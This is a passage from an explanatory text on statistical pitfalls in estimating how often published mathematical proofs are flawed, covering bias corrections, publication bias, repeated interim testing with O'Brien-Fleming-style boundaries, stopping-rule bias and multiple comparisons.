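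The correction can also distort the estimated share of flawed proofs. In the same example, it predicts shares of 0.17% and 1.83%, which average 1.0%, although formalizers found flaws in only 0.83% of the 600 proofs. The correction is useful for comparing cohorts, but the overall share should come from the raw count.

A more serious problem arises if people publish only significant results. With ten exposures, an exact test is significant only if at least nine are in the same cohort. When the true ratio is 2, the test is significant about 10% of the time, almost always in the right direction. Every analyst who found a significant rise would therefore estimate a ratio of at least 9. Firth's correction would reduce 9 to 6.3, which is still more than three times the true ratio.

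### Looking at the data every year

Testing for a trend every year as formalizations accumulate, and announcing one as soon as the result is significant, makes a false alarm more likely with each test. In 1969 Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated how quickly this risk grows. If nothing has changed and each test at the 5% level follows an equal amount of new data, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten.

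Clinical trials avoid this by deciding in advance how much of the 5% to use at each look. The software *lrschoenfeld*, which calculates sample sizes with Schoenfeld's formula, can take such a plan as input. By default it assumes a single look, but for several looks it uses an O'Brien-Fleming-style rule, which requires very strong evidence early on.

Under the original version of that rule, with five equally spaced looks, a result is significant if the p-value is below 0.000005 at the first look, 0.0013 at the second, 0.008 at the third, 0.023 at the fourth or 0.041 at the last. The overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%, and the study needs about 3% more flaws than it would with a single test, or 70 instead of 68.

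Interim analyses should be scheduled by the number of flaws exposed, because that number determines the precision. A study that plans for 70 flaws would test after 14, 28, 42, 56 and 70, however many years that takes. Even a split of 14 to 0 would not be significant at the first analysis, which protects against overreacting to an early cluster of flaws.

The rule for when to stop formalizing can also bias the flawed share. Suppose 2% of proofs are flawed, and each team formalizes papers until it finds a flaw, then reports one divided by the number of papers checked. Some teams find a flaw in the first few papers and report a very high share, which raises the average report to 8%, four times the true value. A team can avoid this bias by fixing the number of papers beforehand and checking all of them.

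Other choices create the same risk as repeated looks. An analyst could split the papers at 1970, 1975 or 1980, count only false theorems or every grade of flaw, and keep trying combinations until one is significant. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. These tests would overlap, so the risk would be lower, but still well above 5%. Anyone who plans to analyse Axiom's errata should therefore choose the dividing year and the grades before reading the list.
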